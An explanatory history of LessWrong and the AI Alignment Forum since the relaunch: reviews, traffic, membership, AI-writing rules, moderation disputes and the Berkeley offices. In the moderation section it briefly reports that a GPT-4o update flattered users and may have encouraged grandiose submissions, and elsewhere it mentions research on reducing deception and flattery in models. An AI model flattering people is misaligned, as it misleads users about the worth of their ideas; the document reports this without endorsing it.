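By design, posts drop off the frontpage as they age. To bring back the best writing, the team started a yearly review in which users judge posts at least a year after publication. The first review took place at the end of 2019 and covered posts from 2018. The team considered using ordinary karma but thought it didn't let voters distinguish sharply enough between good posts and great ones. In the first plan, users with at least 1,000 karma would rate each post from 1 to 10, with a 6 or more meaning that they would be happy to see it in a collection of the year's best. The team eventually chose quadratic voting. Each voter gets a fixed number of points, and every additional vote for the same post uses more points than the last, so voters have to decide which posts they care about most.

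The delay before the review removes some of the advantage that news and fashionable topics have in their first few days, and it gives reviewers time to see whether claims have held up. Established users keep their influence, because only they have enough karma to vote. By the end of 2025 the site was showing forecasts of which of that year's posts would win their review a year later.

In 2017, readers had asked for a glossary of the community's jargon and a working search function. In 2020 the team added tags, which group posts by subject, and merged them with the wiki, so a subject's page can hold both an explanatory article and a list of posts. In February 2025 LessWrong imported the articles from Arbital, the site Habryka had hoped would make his own project unnecessary. The founders had liked Arbital's networks of linked concepts, with overview pages and previews that appeared when a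 reader pointed at a link. Arbital had never attracted many users, and the import put its explanations on a site that people still visited.

### Did people come back?

Users who commented on the March 2018 vote already said the site was once again a good place to read and talk. But these users had stayed or returned, so their comments don't show how many others had. Lightcone's Google Analytics data, which covers more people, shows 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, with nearly twice as many users as in 2024. That is about 60,000 page views a day, compared with an average of 18,000 on the old site between 2009 and 2017.

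The comparison isn't exact, because Google's software and the internet have changed since then. Public interest in AI grew enormously, and language models now send hundreds or thousands of people a day to LessWrong, so any large archive on the subject might have seen much of the same growth. The amount of writing is a better test, since the most common complaint about the old site was that it had too little. Users published 748 posts in November 2025, and 536 of them came from people outside Inkhaven, Lightcone's blogging residency. The number of submissions would exaggerate the recovery, because an increasing number come from AI models and moderators reject many of them. Karma would too, because votes now carry more points than they did before 2017.

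There is less agreement about quality. One regular wrote that by September 2025 the frontpage felt "corporate" and the interesting discussion had moved to short, informal posts, and that the Inkhaven writers later made the main posts lively again. People made a similar complaint about the old frontpage in 2016.

### New code in 2025 and a departure in 2026

For years the EA Forum ran its own version of the relaunch software and copied over LessWrong's changes. In 2021 the two teams merged their versions and chose the name ForumMagnum, as a LessWrong developer explained in the comments on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*.

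By 2025 this software was, in Habryka's words, "buckling under its own weight", which slowed the site and confused the AI programming assistants that the team had begun to use. The team reorganised much of the code and moved it to Next.js, the framework behind Lightcone's other websites. This took about eight months of staff time, or roughly $155,000 at the average salary Lightcone reported for the end of 2024, well over the $90,000 that started the project. Habryka says that the site is now faster than ever, which is about all that readers would have noticed, and that the assistants make fewer mistakes. The decision was controversial among his own staff.

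They were more likely to notice a new feed on the frontpage, which picks new and archived posts and comments that it predicts each reader will like. Habryka spends about two hours a day reading LessWrong, and even he could no longer find what he wanted in the plain list of recent comments. He isn't satisfied with the feed either, because it shows him too many old posts and long branching arguments are hard to display in it. A deeper problem is that Salamon had wanted everyone to read the same things, and a personal feed gives each reader a different selection. A busy site may have no better choice, but the feed makes the curated posts and the yearly review more important, because they are the same for everyone.

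In June 2026 the EA Forum announced that it was leaving ForumMagnum. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, gave reasons much like those once given for abandoning the Reddit code: the software was old, hosting was expensive, and repairs were slow, including after crashes. CEA by then had less than one full-time engineer for the forum and needed software that was cheaper to maintain. ForumMagnum had saved CEA from writing a forum from scratch, but it was better suited to a team with several programmers. The move also weakened a link between the two communities. A user who tried to copy an EA Forum post to LessWrong with the usual button got an error message, apparently because the new software didn't yet support the feature.

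## The AI Alignment Forum

Around 2017, ideas about AI alignment spread mostly through private conversations with a few researchers. Newcomers who didn't know them could read LessWrong or the blogs of AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The LessWrong team thought that none of these places suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field, and that readers couldn't tell how much knowledge a writer assumed. In 2016, Salamon had made much the same complaint about the rationalists.

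Alignment researchers already had one forum of their own, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened around 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It was devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that the team was replacing the site because it was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, and because researchers with other approaches also needed to talk to one another. The team built the new forum on LessWrong's new code and opened a trial version on 10 July 2018.

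The official launch followed on 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, wrote on MIRI's website that a core goal was to help new people start doing technical work. In the forum's launch FAQ, the team explained that two decades earlier it might have started a journal or a conference, but it expected an online forum to provide faster and more thorough peer review.

Some of the first users had trouble moving equations onto the new site. They had been able to write an essay full of equations in an outside editor and paste it into the old site with only small changes, but now they had to copy formulas one at a time. Editing a pasted formula also silently changed the original, a bug that one researcher said "made me doubt my sanity". The same researcher expected parts of these essays to end up in formal papers, so clumsy copying meant doing the work twice.

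### How the two sites fit together

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database, and the Alignment Forum displays a selected part of it. Every post members publish on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. The Alignment Forum shows only the replies written by members and those that members or moderators have selected. The team wanted specialists to be able to hold a focused discussion while newcomers read it and sometimes joined in.

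Suppose a student who isn't a member finds a mistake in a member's proof. She comments on LessWrong, where other users can reply and vote immediately. If a member thinks her comment is good enough, he promotes it to the Alignment Forum, where it appears under the original post. She still owns the comment and can answer replies to it. She also starts earning a second kind of karma, which lets her vote on Alignment Forum posts, though she can't publish freely there.

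The team kept this second score separate so that it would reflect the opinions of technical researchers. Visitors to the Alignment Forum see only that score. On LessWrong, each user has a main total that combines both kinds of karma and a separate total for the Alignment Forum. An essay that is popular on LessWrong but not among specialists can therefore have very different scores on the two sites.

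Some LessWrong users disliked this from the start. One objected to having more explicit ranks on the site and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". Another hoped everyone would someday be able to define their own group of trusted voters, so that the Alignment Forum would be one filter among many. The EigenKarma volunteers later tried to build something similar.

### Who gets to be a member

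Members can publish without review and promote other people's work. There are so few members mainly because they have the power to promote. In 2018 the team planned to let moderators from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, invite new members, because these moderators knew the field better than web developers did.

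In the replies to *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described the usual routes to membership. People could write LessWrong comments that members promoted, do alignment work that the moderator already knew and thought good, or come to an event whose guests the moderators wanted as members. The last two are easier for people who already have contacts in the field. Doing excellent alignment research for a living isn't enough. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in August 2021, explains that several existing members usually have to be excited about someone's work first.

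Peter Hase, a doctoral student who studied interpretability (working out what happens inside neural networks), found all this baffling. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, Hase (2021) wrote that he had applied for membership twice in 2020 and again before the following April, and heard nothing. Meanwhile, he and a member, Owen Shen, wrote a review of recent interpretability research that summarized 70 papers. Shen posted it and the moderators listed Hase as co-author, but the software didn't allow Hase to reply to comments on it.

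Hase worried more about what other AI researchers would think. Many of them already considered long-term AI safety a fringe subject, and he expected them to take it less seriously if they learned that its main forum had no working application process and that outsiders had to comment through a site about rationality. By then that site also had political associations, because newspaper coverage had made Scott Alexander a controversial figure.

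Habryka apologised for the silence and called the problem with comments a bug, but he defended the closed membership. He said that almost every researcher he asked while planning the site had refused to take part in an open online forum, because most such forums are bad. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to keep enough people, and many of the researchers he wanted were already reading LessWrong. He compared membership to being a journal's editor. Commenting on LessWrong is easy by comparison, and much easier than getting a reply into a journal.

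These are good reasons to have a filter, but they don't show that it worked. The moderators had considered Hase and decided against him for the time being. Habryka conceded that they might have a blind spot about interpretability, since much of that work appeared in ordinary computer science venues where they weren't looking. He said he might later "feel really silly" about the decision.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had written some of the launch material, agreed with Habryka about the facts but expected academics to compare the Alignment Forum with a conference, to which anyone can submit a paper. Shah thought the forum was more like the private conversations between researchers at a conference, but admitted that this didn't fit Hase's post, which was close to a publishable academic survey.

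The discussion also showed how loosely promotion worked. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post. Another regular user hadn't known that LessWrong comments were promoted. Habryka said a few members did almost all of the promoting. A LessWrong writer whose posts had been copied to the Forum haphazardly asked either for some control over which were chosen or for all of them to be removed, because visitors might judge the writer's work by an arbitrary sample.

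By August 2021, non-members could submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Moderators promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence, which is nearly what Hase had suggested. Submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, whatever the moderators decide. This answered Habryka's objection to ordinary submission queues, in which authors may spend dozens of hours on something nobody reads. He had also estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff, and a one-sentence explanation was a compromise that required much less work.

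Membership stayed closed. In 2018 the team said there were 50 to 100 members, and it thought the whole field was about that size. It gave the same number in 2021, after several hundred people had contributed, so the members had gone from most of the field to a small part of it. An independent board with representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions, but the team does not name the board's members in the FAQ.

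### What researchers used it for

The launch included introductory sequences, which the team released at about a post a day. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Shah, then at CHAI, compiled *Value Learning*, about whether an AI system could learn what people want. Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* described a way to train AI systems by having people work with the help of earlier versions.

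Even so, the usual advice to beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, which was a long list of blog posts in no useful order. One reader who followed the official reading list in late 2021 began with an illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*, because it was listed first, and found it a confusing introduction.

Before the launch, 34 of the people invited to the trial forecast how much they would write, and their answers added up to about one post and 3.2 comments a day. The FAQ from August 2021 lists about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018, or about two posts and nine comments a day over the roughly 1,000 days after the launch. That is well above the forecast, but it includes writing by many people outside the original 34.

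The same 34 people rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of posts, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). They gave 4.4 to new theory like that done at MIRI or CHAI and 4.2 to machine learning research like that done at OpenAI or DeepMind. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive got 2.2, or about one post every three or four months. Yet one of the three top-voted posts that the team singled out in 2021 was "Are we in an AI overhang?", which discussed whether companies could soon build much larger AI systems.

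The most detailed outside analysis, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau et al., 2022), came out the following year. It compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with alignment papers on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journal review. Posts on the Alignment Forum had increased quickly since 2017, and a few prolific authors had written a large share of them. Six people had more than 60 articles each across the two sites. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, so the available figures predate ChatGPT, which brought many more people into the field.

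### Peer review without reviewers

The team called the forum's votes a kind of peer review. However, a journal's referees are specialists who are supposed to read the whole paper and write down what is wrong with it, while a voter can upvote a proof without checking it. By 2021 the average post had about 4.5 comments. Some comments are as thorough as any referee's report, but nobody has to write one. The posts that most need checking are the most technical ones, which the fewest people are able to check.

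Many people in the field wanted more than this, including Shah and staff at Open Philanthropy. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the LessWrong team asked users to review alignment posts as a trial, to learn how a proper process might work. The writer had hesitated to set up anything official because of a lack of time to maintain it and because researchers in such a young field hadn't yet agreed on what good work looked like. The lack of agreed standards is a real difficulty, but it applies to karma too, and reviewers at least have to state their standards, whereas voters don't have to give reasons.

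Some evidence supports the charge of insularity. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, a shorter account of the 2022 work, Kirchner and colleagues used software to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for articles on similar topics. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups. The group they named "alignment foundations" contained most of the field's early influential work. Most of the group's articles had appeared on the Alignment Forum, a few authors had written a larger share of them than in any other group, and they had little connection with the more applied research. Kirchner and colleagues called the group "insular".

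Part of that gap may come from the method. The authors warned that the different formats of posts and papers could bias the numbers. They had also missed many recent arXiv papers at first, and adding these filled in some of the gap between foundations and applied work. The Alignment Forum may not have caused the rest. Habryka had pointed out in his reply to Hase that interpretability research was much easier to publish in existing journals than work on agent foundations. If the theorists had nowhere else to publish, they would have been isolated with or without a website, and the Alignment Forum at least made their work public. However, its admission rules can't have helped, because they gave the power to promote work to people whom the existing members already admired.

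### Its role in 2025 and 2026

The rules have hardly changed. In September 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page still carried the 2021 FAQ, which put membership at 50 to 100 and recommended four sequences, the newest by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher. Readers had complained in the comments that the list was badly out of date and had nothing on interpretability. A team member agreed and offered to paste in a new paragraph if anyone would write one. This neglect is notable for a site that set out to help newcomers, and it suggests that the Alignment Forum gets little of the team's attention.

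Much research now appears elsewhere first. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce known faults in other AI models, such as deception and flattery. The five agents shared a forum where they posted each method and its score. The study appeared on a blog run by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme had hosted the work. What seems to be the same study went up on arXiv in August 2026 under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had also led the 2022 analysis of the Alignment Forum.

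The Alignment Forum still attracts long arguments about the state of the field, which are harder to place on a company blog or in a journal. *How hard a problem is alignment?* surveys four or five years of progress, measures it against a well-known list of difficulties by Yudkowsky, and refers readers to a recent essay by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. This is close to what Salamon had asked for, where writers answer one another and expect readers to know the earlier pieces. At least one full-time alignment researcher credits the two sites with most of the progress he has made since 2021.

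A member of the LessWrong team has since written that the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all discussion of alignment. This seems to conflict with the launch announcement, which promised "a single online hub", but it describes the present situation fairly well. The same person wished that alignment researchers had another forum, because LessWrong would then have more freedom to shape its own culture. When the Alignment Forum began, nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and the team could expect the same of newcomers. It is harder to expect this of someone who only wants to post about interpretability.

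Researchers are also starting the kind of journal that the team decided against in 2018. The organisers of *An Alignment Journal* plan to fund it with philanthropic money and hand control to an editorial board of researchers. One of their first advisers is Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. His biography on the journal's website links to his Alignment Forum profile beside his list of academic publications.

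## AI posts, newcomers and moderation since ChatGPT

LessWrong was already mainly a site about AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2021, none of its main subject tags, such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling, covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the other subjects held steady, and by autumn the frontpage was often almost entirely about AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of the LessWrong team, is the source of these figures, which exclude posts with negative karma. AI's share was even larger among posts with higher scores.

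The writer gave several explanations. In April Yudkowsky had published an essay announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, in which he treated human extinction as close to certain, and he followed it with a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time. Programmes that recruited people into alignment research had also begun to produce full-time researchers with work to post.

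Other subjects lost prominence, though people wrote about them as much as before. If 30 of every 100 posts were about AI and the other 70 stayed constant, AI posts would have to grow from 30 to 105, or 3.5 times as many, to make up 60% of the total. The frontpage has limited space, so an increase that large in one subject pushes most of the others off it.

The team didn't restrict AI posts. It asked Duncan Sabien to turn CFAR's workshop handbook into a series for the site, and chose a weekend's reading for newcomers from the roughly 400 essays in the Sequences. In January 2023 it began ranking posts on rationality and on how the world works higher by default. Readers can also raise or lower any tag for themselves. Some users wanted to move all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum, but the team reserved the Forum for a selection of good work and thought that moving the posts wouldn't change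 what people were thinking about.

ChatGPT seems to have changed what the AI posts were about. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compared 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from the years before and after its release. The researchers separated "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using existing models to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and software assigned each post to the kind it resembled more. The share of tangible risks grew after ChatGPT and again, by less, after GPT-4. Most writers covered both kinds, so the community hadn't split into two camps. But one of the "tangible" examples was about people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. Later posts were bound to mention ChatGPT more often, so part of the shift may be a change of vocabulary.

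### How much the audience grew

Lightcone reported that nearly twice as many people used LessWrong in 2025 as in 2024. Habryka added a footnote saying that AI agents, programs that browse the web on someone's behalf, had made Google's statistics less reliable, and that the figures probably overstated the increase by a factor of about two. If so, the number of users rose by about 50%, which would mean about 3.2 million users in 2025 instead of 4.2 million. Sessions and page views would have risen by about a third instead of 65%, with about 18 million page views instead of 22 million.

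Even the corrected growth is hard to reconcile with Lightcone's earlier figures. A year before, Lightcone had told donors that LessWrong received around 20 million views a year from around 3 million users. The uncorrected 2025 totals are only 40% higher for users and 10% higher for views. The earlier numbers were rounded and may have covered different months, but they make a near doubling look unlikely.

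*From Paperclips to Bombs* cites a figure of nearly 1.7 million monthly visits to LessWrong in 2025 from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. That is about 20 million visits a year, roughly one for each page view Lightcone counted, so the two figures probably measure different things.

Habryka has said that most of this traffic goes to posts more than a year old, so much of it has little to do with current discussion. One critic of Lightcone's appeals also objected to treating volume as a benefit in itself, because writers who post on LessWrong might otherwise keep up their own blogs, which he thought were more visible and less prone to groupthink. That is a fair objection to counting every new post as a gain, but testing it would also require counting what has happened on the blogs.

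### Getting a first post accepted

Moderators read each new user's first post or comment before it appears. One moderator has compared a first post to a job application. If the moderators accept the submission, the writer becomes an "approved user" and can publish without review, though moderators have put a small number of established users back under review. Rejected posts appear on a public moderation page with the reason for rejection.

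Since 2023 the software has limited how often even approved users can post and comment if their karma is low or negative. Established users' votes carry more weight, so a few of their downvotes can be enough to limit a newcomer. Moderators can also set limits manually for individual users.

Habryka says that by the end of 2025 the amount of new material had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. The team rebuilt the moderators' screen in the style of Superhuman, an email program designed for clearing messages quickly. He estimates that this cut processing time by about 40%. If submissions tripled and each one took 60% as long, the moderators would still have had 80% more work. Automatic rejection removes some of this work. One user who searched the public list found about 12 cases in six months of moderators rejecting AI writing by hand, while software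 had handled the vast majority.

Habryka's fundraising appeal for 2026 included a chart of rejected posts per month, which jumped in March 2025. He blamed the release of the "super sycophantic GPT-4o", a version of OpenAI's chatbot that flattered its users, but the dates don't fit. OpenAI released the update known for its flattery on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It had released another GPT-4o update on 27 March, too late to affect most of that month.

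The flattery theory has some plausibility, since people are more likely to submit a grand theory if a chatbot has just called it brilliant, and GPT-4o may have been flattering people before April. But LessWrong also published its first full rules on AI writing in March 2025, and stricter enforcement could account for some of the jump.

### Rules for text written with AI

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* set out those first rules for using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Authors who used AI help had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could also put AI text in a labelled section that readers clicked to open. In practice, the style rule worked as a ban. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new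 users but "very inconsistently" on established ones.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in March 2026. Text now counts as AI output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Light AI editing, code and AI help with research don't count. Authors must put AI output in a new kind of block that names the model. Software rejects posts by newcomers and established users alike if they score too high on an AI detector, and the moderators have lowered the score that triggers a rejection. The detector ignores text inside the blocks, but the moderators still judge first posts and would probably turn down one that was entirely inside a block.

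The moderators' main argument is that readers treat writing as testimony. Someone who writes that a result surprised them is reporting their own experience. If a model wrote that sentence and the author wasn't surprised, it is false, however polished it is. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author may also have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't confident of it. Habryka rejected a general label for posts written partly with AI because readers still wouldn't know which statements to trust.

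Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover his own popular posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose that sounds like him, and then edits the result. Habryka replied that transcribing speech was a separate matter and that light editing afterwards was fine. Another moderator had run Nanda's posts through the detector, and all of them scored zero. This shows that the detector measures how a text sounds rather than how much of it a model wrote, so a skilled user can get heavy AI help past it. The moderators then have to rely on the author's honesty. Habryka had little confidence in authors' judgement, because he had seen even high-karma users misjudge how much of a text was still their own.

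Some users thought the restrictions were a mistake. One called them a form of chauvinism against machines and suggested a separate section where AI writing could compete on its merits. Another thought automated alignment research might be valuable enough that the site should encourage people to submit it. A moderator asked that user to look at the list of rejected posts and say whether more unmarked AI text would help. The list is good evidence of what people submit now, but not of what they will submit when models write better. Several readers who wanted to skip AI text complained instead that the blocks marking it were hard to notice because little more than the typeface changed.

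The plain design was deliberate. Habryka feared that a more obtrusive block would discourage authors from labelling their text, or from using AI at all. He regularly uses an AI tool in LessWrong's editor to suggest what might come next when he is stuck. Another moderator was more worried about the effect of AI writing on the site's culture and wanted the blocks to look like quotations. In that moderator's view, a writer who publishes a paragraph is telling readers that it is worth their time, and can't promise that without having thought it through.

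Rules about wording also do little to prevent errors of fact. The moderators had curated a post about solar storms whose research relied partly on AI. Jeffrey Heninger, a LessWrong user, showed it to an expert and reported that the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post conceded that it had more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main argument held up. One reader concluded that knowing which facts came from a model mattered more than knowing which sentences did. Another replied that people had always done careless research with Google, and that the author was responsible either way.

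The EA Forum, which also receives many AI posts, began in July 2026 to label posts automatically according to their score on Pangram, the commercial detector LessWrong's moderators use. It had previously asked authors to say when they used AI, but careful people disclosed too much and careless ones too little. The detector's accuracy matters more to LessWrong than to the EA Forum, because a wrongly flagged post gets an unfair label on the EA Forum but doesn't appear on LessWrong until its author persuades a moderator to intervene.

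### The ban on Said Achmiz

The longest moderation dispute of 2025 was about how people should criticise each other. In August, Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had commented on the site since before the relaunch and was a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka estimated that he had spent about 100 hours almost every year since the relaunch trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

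Moderators had first threatened Achmiz with a ban about eight years earlier, and he had replied that he would rather leave than change. He neither left nor changed, and they didn't ban him. In April 2023 Raymond Arnold suspended both Achmiz and Sabien in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, after a quarrel across many posts. When Achmiz came back, he was limited to three comments per post per week for three months. In the summer of 2025, an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz and others called the author a coward, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long used the site, argued that authors shouldn't be able to ban commenters. Four of the threads Habryka listed from these years total about 192,000 words.

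Habryka based his case on the difference in effort between critics and authors. A critic can post a short question, such as a request for examples, in a tone that implies the author has been negligent. He guessed that an answer good enough to satisfy readers takes about five times as long to write as the question. The critic can also leave at any time, while an author who stops replying seems to have no answer. If anyone objected to the implied accusation, Achmiz would deny that he had made one. Achmiz had also written that authors always owe a reply to a simple request for clarification and that readers should take silence as ignorance. The moderators said that authors had no such duty, but most of the people Achmiz questioned never saw that statement.

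Habryka also suspected that authors might mistake the scores in such threads for the opinion of the whole site. He thought that after a few replies, almost everyone still voting was either a moderator or part of a small group with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments, and that all of them had powerful votes. He admitted he wasn't sure of this, because he doesn't look at how people vote.

He justified a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains X from an offence and has a probability p of being caught, a punishment C deters him only if p × C exceeds X. When the gain is 10 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the punishment has to be worse than 100. Veiled hostility is harder to prove than an open insult, so by this reasoning it needs a heavier penalty. The argument leaves out the possibility of error. A comment vague enough to hide an insult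 is also easy to mistake for one, and a heavier penalty does more harm when the moderator is wrong.

Achmiz replied that Habryka had presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as Achmiz's failure to learn. Habryka had compared him to someone who keeps interrupting a mathematics seminar with questions that are easy to answer. Achmiz invited readers to find all his comments asking for examples and count how often anyone had readily supplied some. This would be a useful test, although authors who found him tiresome might also have declined to answer easy questions. He added that the moderators had started most of the very long threads and kept them going. He would have preferred a good way to ignore users, separate sections with different standards, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comments.

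They also argued about whether he had driven writers away. Achmiz said that no leading author had clearly named him as a top reason for not posting. Habryka then found a comment in which Sabien said he had published an essay elsewhere because he couldn't keep Achmiz out of the discussion on LessWrong. Arnold had counted seven complaints in 2023 from users with at least 2,000 karma. Another critic, Lukas Gloor, had called Achmiz's way of asking questions one of the most off-putting things about the site, but added a year later that he could remember no recent examples. But nobody can count the weak posts that people improved, or never published, because they expected Achmiz to question them.

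His supporters valued that pressure. A friend opened *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, from May 2026, by comparing him to Socrates for knowing what he didn't know. The friend suggested that an author who can't explain an idea to Achmiz probably doesn't understand it. Habryka partly agreed, and thought Achmiz had helped protect LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, where people praise one another and keep their criticisms private. But he was more afraid that the site would become a place where people only sneered and fewer and fewer writers offered new ideas.

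In 2016 Salamon had asked writers to answer good criticism and to come back to the site. Achmiz was defending the first request and Habryka the second. Achmiz pressed writers to answer nearly every question he thought worth asking, and Habryka decided that the site was losing too many writers as a result.

Habryka considered asking a panel of judges to rule on such cases, but decided against it because he thought panel members tend to work half-heartedly when they aren't responsible for the result. He allows banned users to publish a defence and encourages his staff to disagree with him in public, but he makes the final decision. Anyone who objects strongly enough can leave or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

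### What readers thought of an AI site

Readers were already divided in 2022, when the team asked them about the change. One, who had been on the site since the beginning, came almost entirely for the AI discussions. Another had hidden the AI tag because the subject caused severe anxiety, but still saw it in untagged posts and was close to blocking the whole site. A third read almost none of the AI posts because they rarely cited earlier work, so it was impossible to tell at a glance whether an idea was new or reinvented. The site was supposed to help people build on each other's thinking, so the third reader's criticism is serious and would apply even if every reader wanted to read about AI.

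The team itself worried that people with other things to offer might see only AI posts and leave. It also thought that LessWrong's advantage in discussing AI came from its general habits of reasoning, so its AI posts would eventually get worse too if the site lost its broader focus. The 2022 post acknowledged that a prominent AI researcher disagreed with the second point.

Others thought AI had made the site more useful. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main public place online for detailed discussion of AI safety research. He had begun to see mainstream news articles link to them. One donor described watching David Bau, a professor who works on interpretability, introduce students to the field with a LessWrong post. The post explained the logit lens, a way of reading a language model's provisional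 predictions partway through its calculations.

Kokotajlo, who says LessWrong was where he learned to think seriously about AI, expects it to matter less from now on. AI has become such a popular subject that people have many other places to discuss it. Habryka also expects LessWrong's ideas to lose influence over the coming decade, as more money comes to depend on the debate and catchier ideas spread faster.

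## Shared offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley

In August 2021 the LessWrong team opened an office in Berkeley, where researchers who had been reading one another online could work together in person. Two months later the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (Habryka, 2021) explains that the old name no longer fitted a group that also made grants, ran events and offered office space to organisations working on humanity's long-term future.

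People who run such offices expect researchers to hear over lunch about work they would never have searched for, and to ask the person at the next desk for help instead of emailing a stranger. They also expect newcomers to find out within days who is working on what. The operator provides the food, desks and meeting rooms, so a group of three doesn't have to sign a lease for a year or more. Constellation, a larger office nearby, argues in its job advertisement *Operations Generalist* that a workspace is open all year, which gives people more time than a conference of a few days to build relationships and continue their conversations.

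### The Lightcone Offices

The Lightcone Offices were in a building run by WeWork, a company that rents out furnished offices at short notice. Lightcone got them running in three weeks to test whether anyone would come. It then spent about a year looking for a permanent home and didn't want a long lease in the meantime. In Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka estimated that this flexibility raised the rent to about one and a half times what it needed to be.

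The offices cost about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Lightcone's staff time cost roughly another $75,000 a year. Habryka's accounts for 2022 show $2.25 million, but this includes the Lighthouses, where visitors to Berkeley could stay for up to three weeks, and covers a summer when Lightcone rented a second floor.

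Members paid nothing to use the offices. About 100 people had more or less permanent access, so the offices cost roughly $1,160 a month per person. Habryka thought that 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests and people who only came to parties. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, which does technical safety research; AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop; and Encultured.

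Ben Pace made many of the decisions about admission. He let in people whose work on existential risk the team respected, and people in good standing among effective altruists, for example because Open Philanthropy or FTX funded them. He kept out people who had lied or committed sexual assault, and people he thought would put many others off working there. In the last year, good standing mattered most. Pace tried to act as a custodian for the whole community, so he made a point of welcoming the first person from a country or organisation with few ties to Berkeley, even if he wasn't excited about their work.

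Before the closure, Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each, asking how closing would affect them and what they thought of the wider community. They told him about good effects he hadn't known of, which he didn't list publicly, and he became more hopeful about building community infrastructure in future. The most specific praise came from someone who had worked there in the summer of 2022 while taking part in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. This person felt they had learned more than three times as fast as before, when they had no other alignment researchers around them. This is one person's impression, and the mentoring may explain some or all of the difference.

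### Why Lightcone closed them

Pace announced the closure in January 2023, and they shut on 24 March. The team had meant to move the offices to the old hotel it was renovating, but Habryka wanted a clean break.

His doubts began before FTX collapsed. In October 2022 he had written a long list of worries about the people he was helping, who included effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers. He thought concern about AI had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably sped up AI progress. He was especially worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers had helped develop the method, and he thought it had made AI easier to sell and attracted a great deal of investment. He also suspected that much alignment research was meant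 to make the field look respectable.

When FTX failed that November, Habryka saw it as an unusually large case of the kind of dishonesty he thought was common around him. He had justified the offices by assuming that this community was roughly on course to solve important problems, which would make "pouring gas into this existing engine" a good use of money. If that assumption was false, a good office might do harm by helping people do the wrong things faster. He thought it was likely enough to be false that the effort was hard to justify, though he didn't claim to know.

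Habryka also thought that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, along with more money, had made people in the Bay Area more anxious about who belonged to the inner circle. He worried about being left out himself, even though he ran Lightcone. He had given in to strong pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. One of Pace's interviewees often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to learn what the community rewarded. Pace remembered a new arrival who said he was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but knew little about Yudkowsky.

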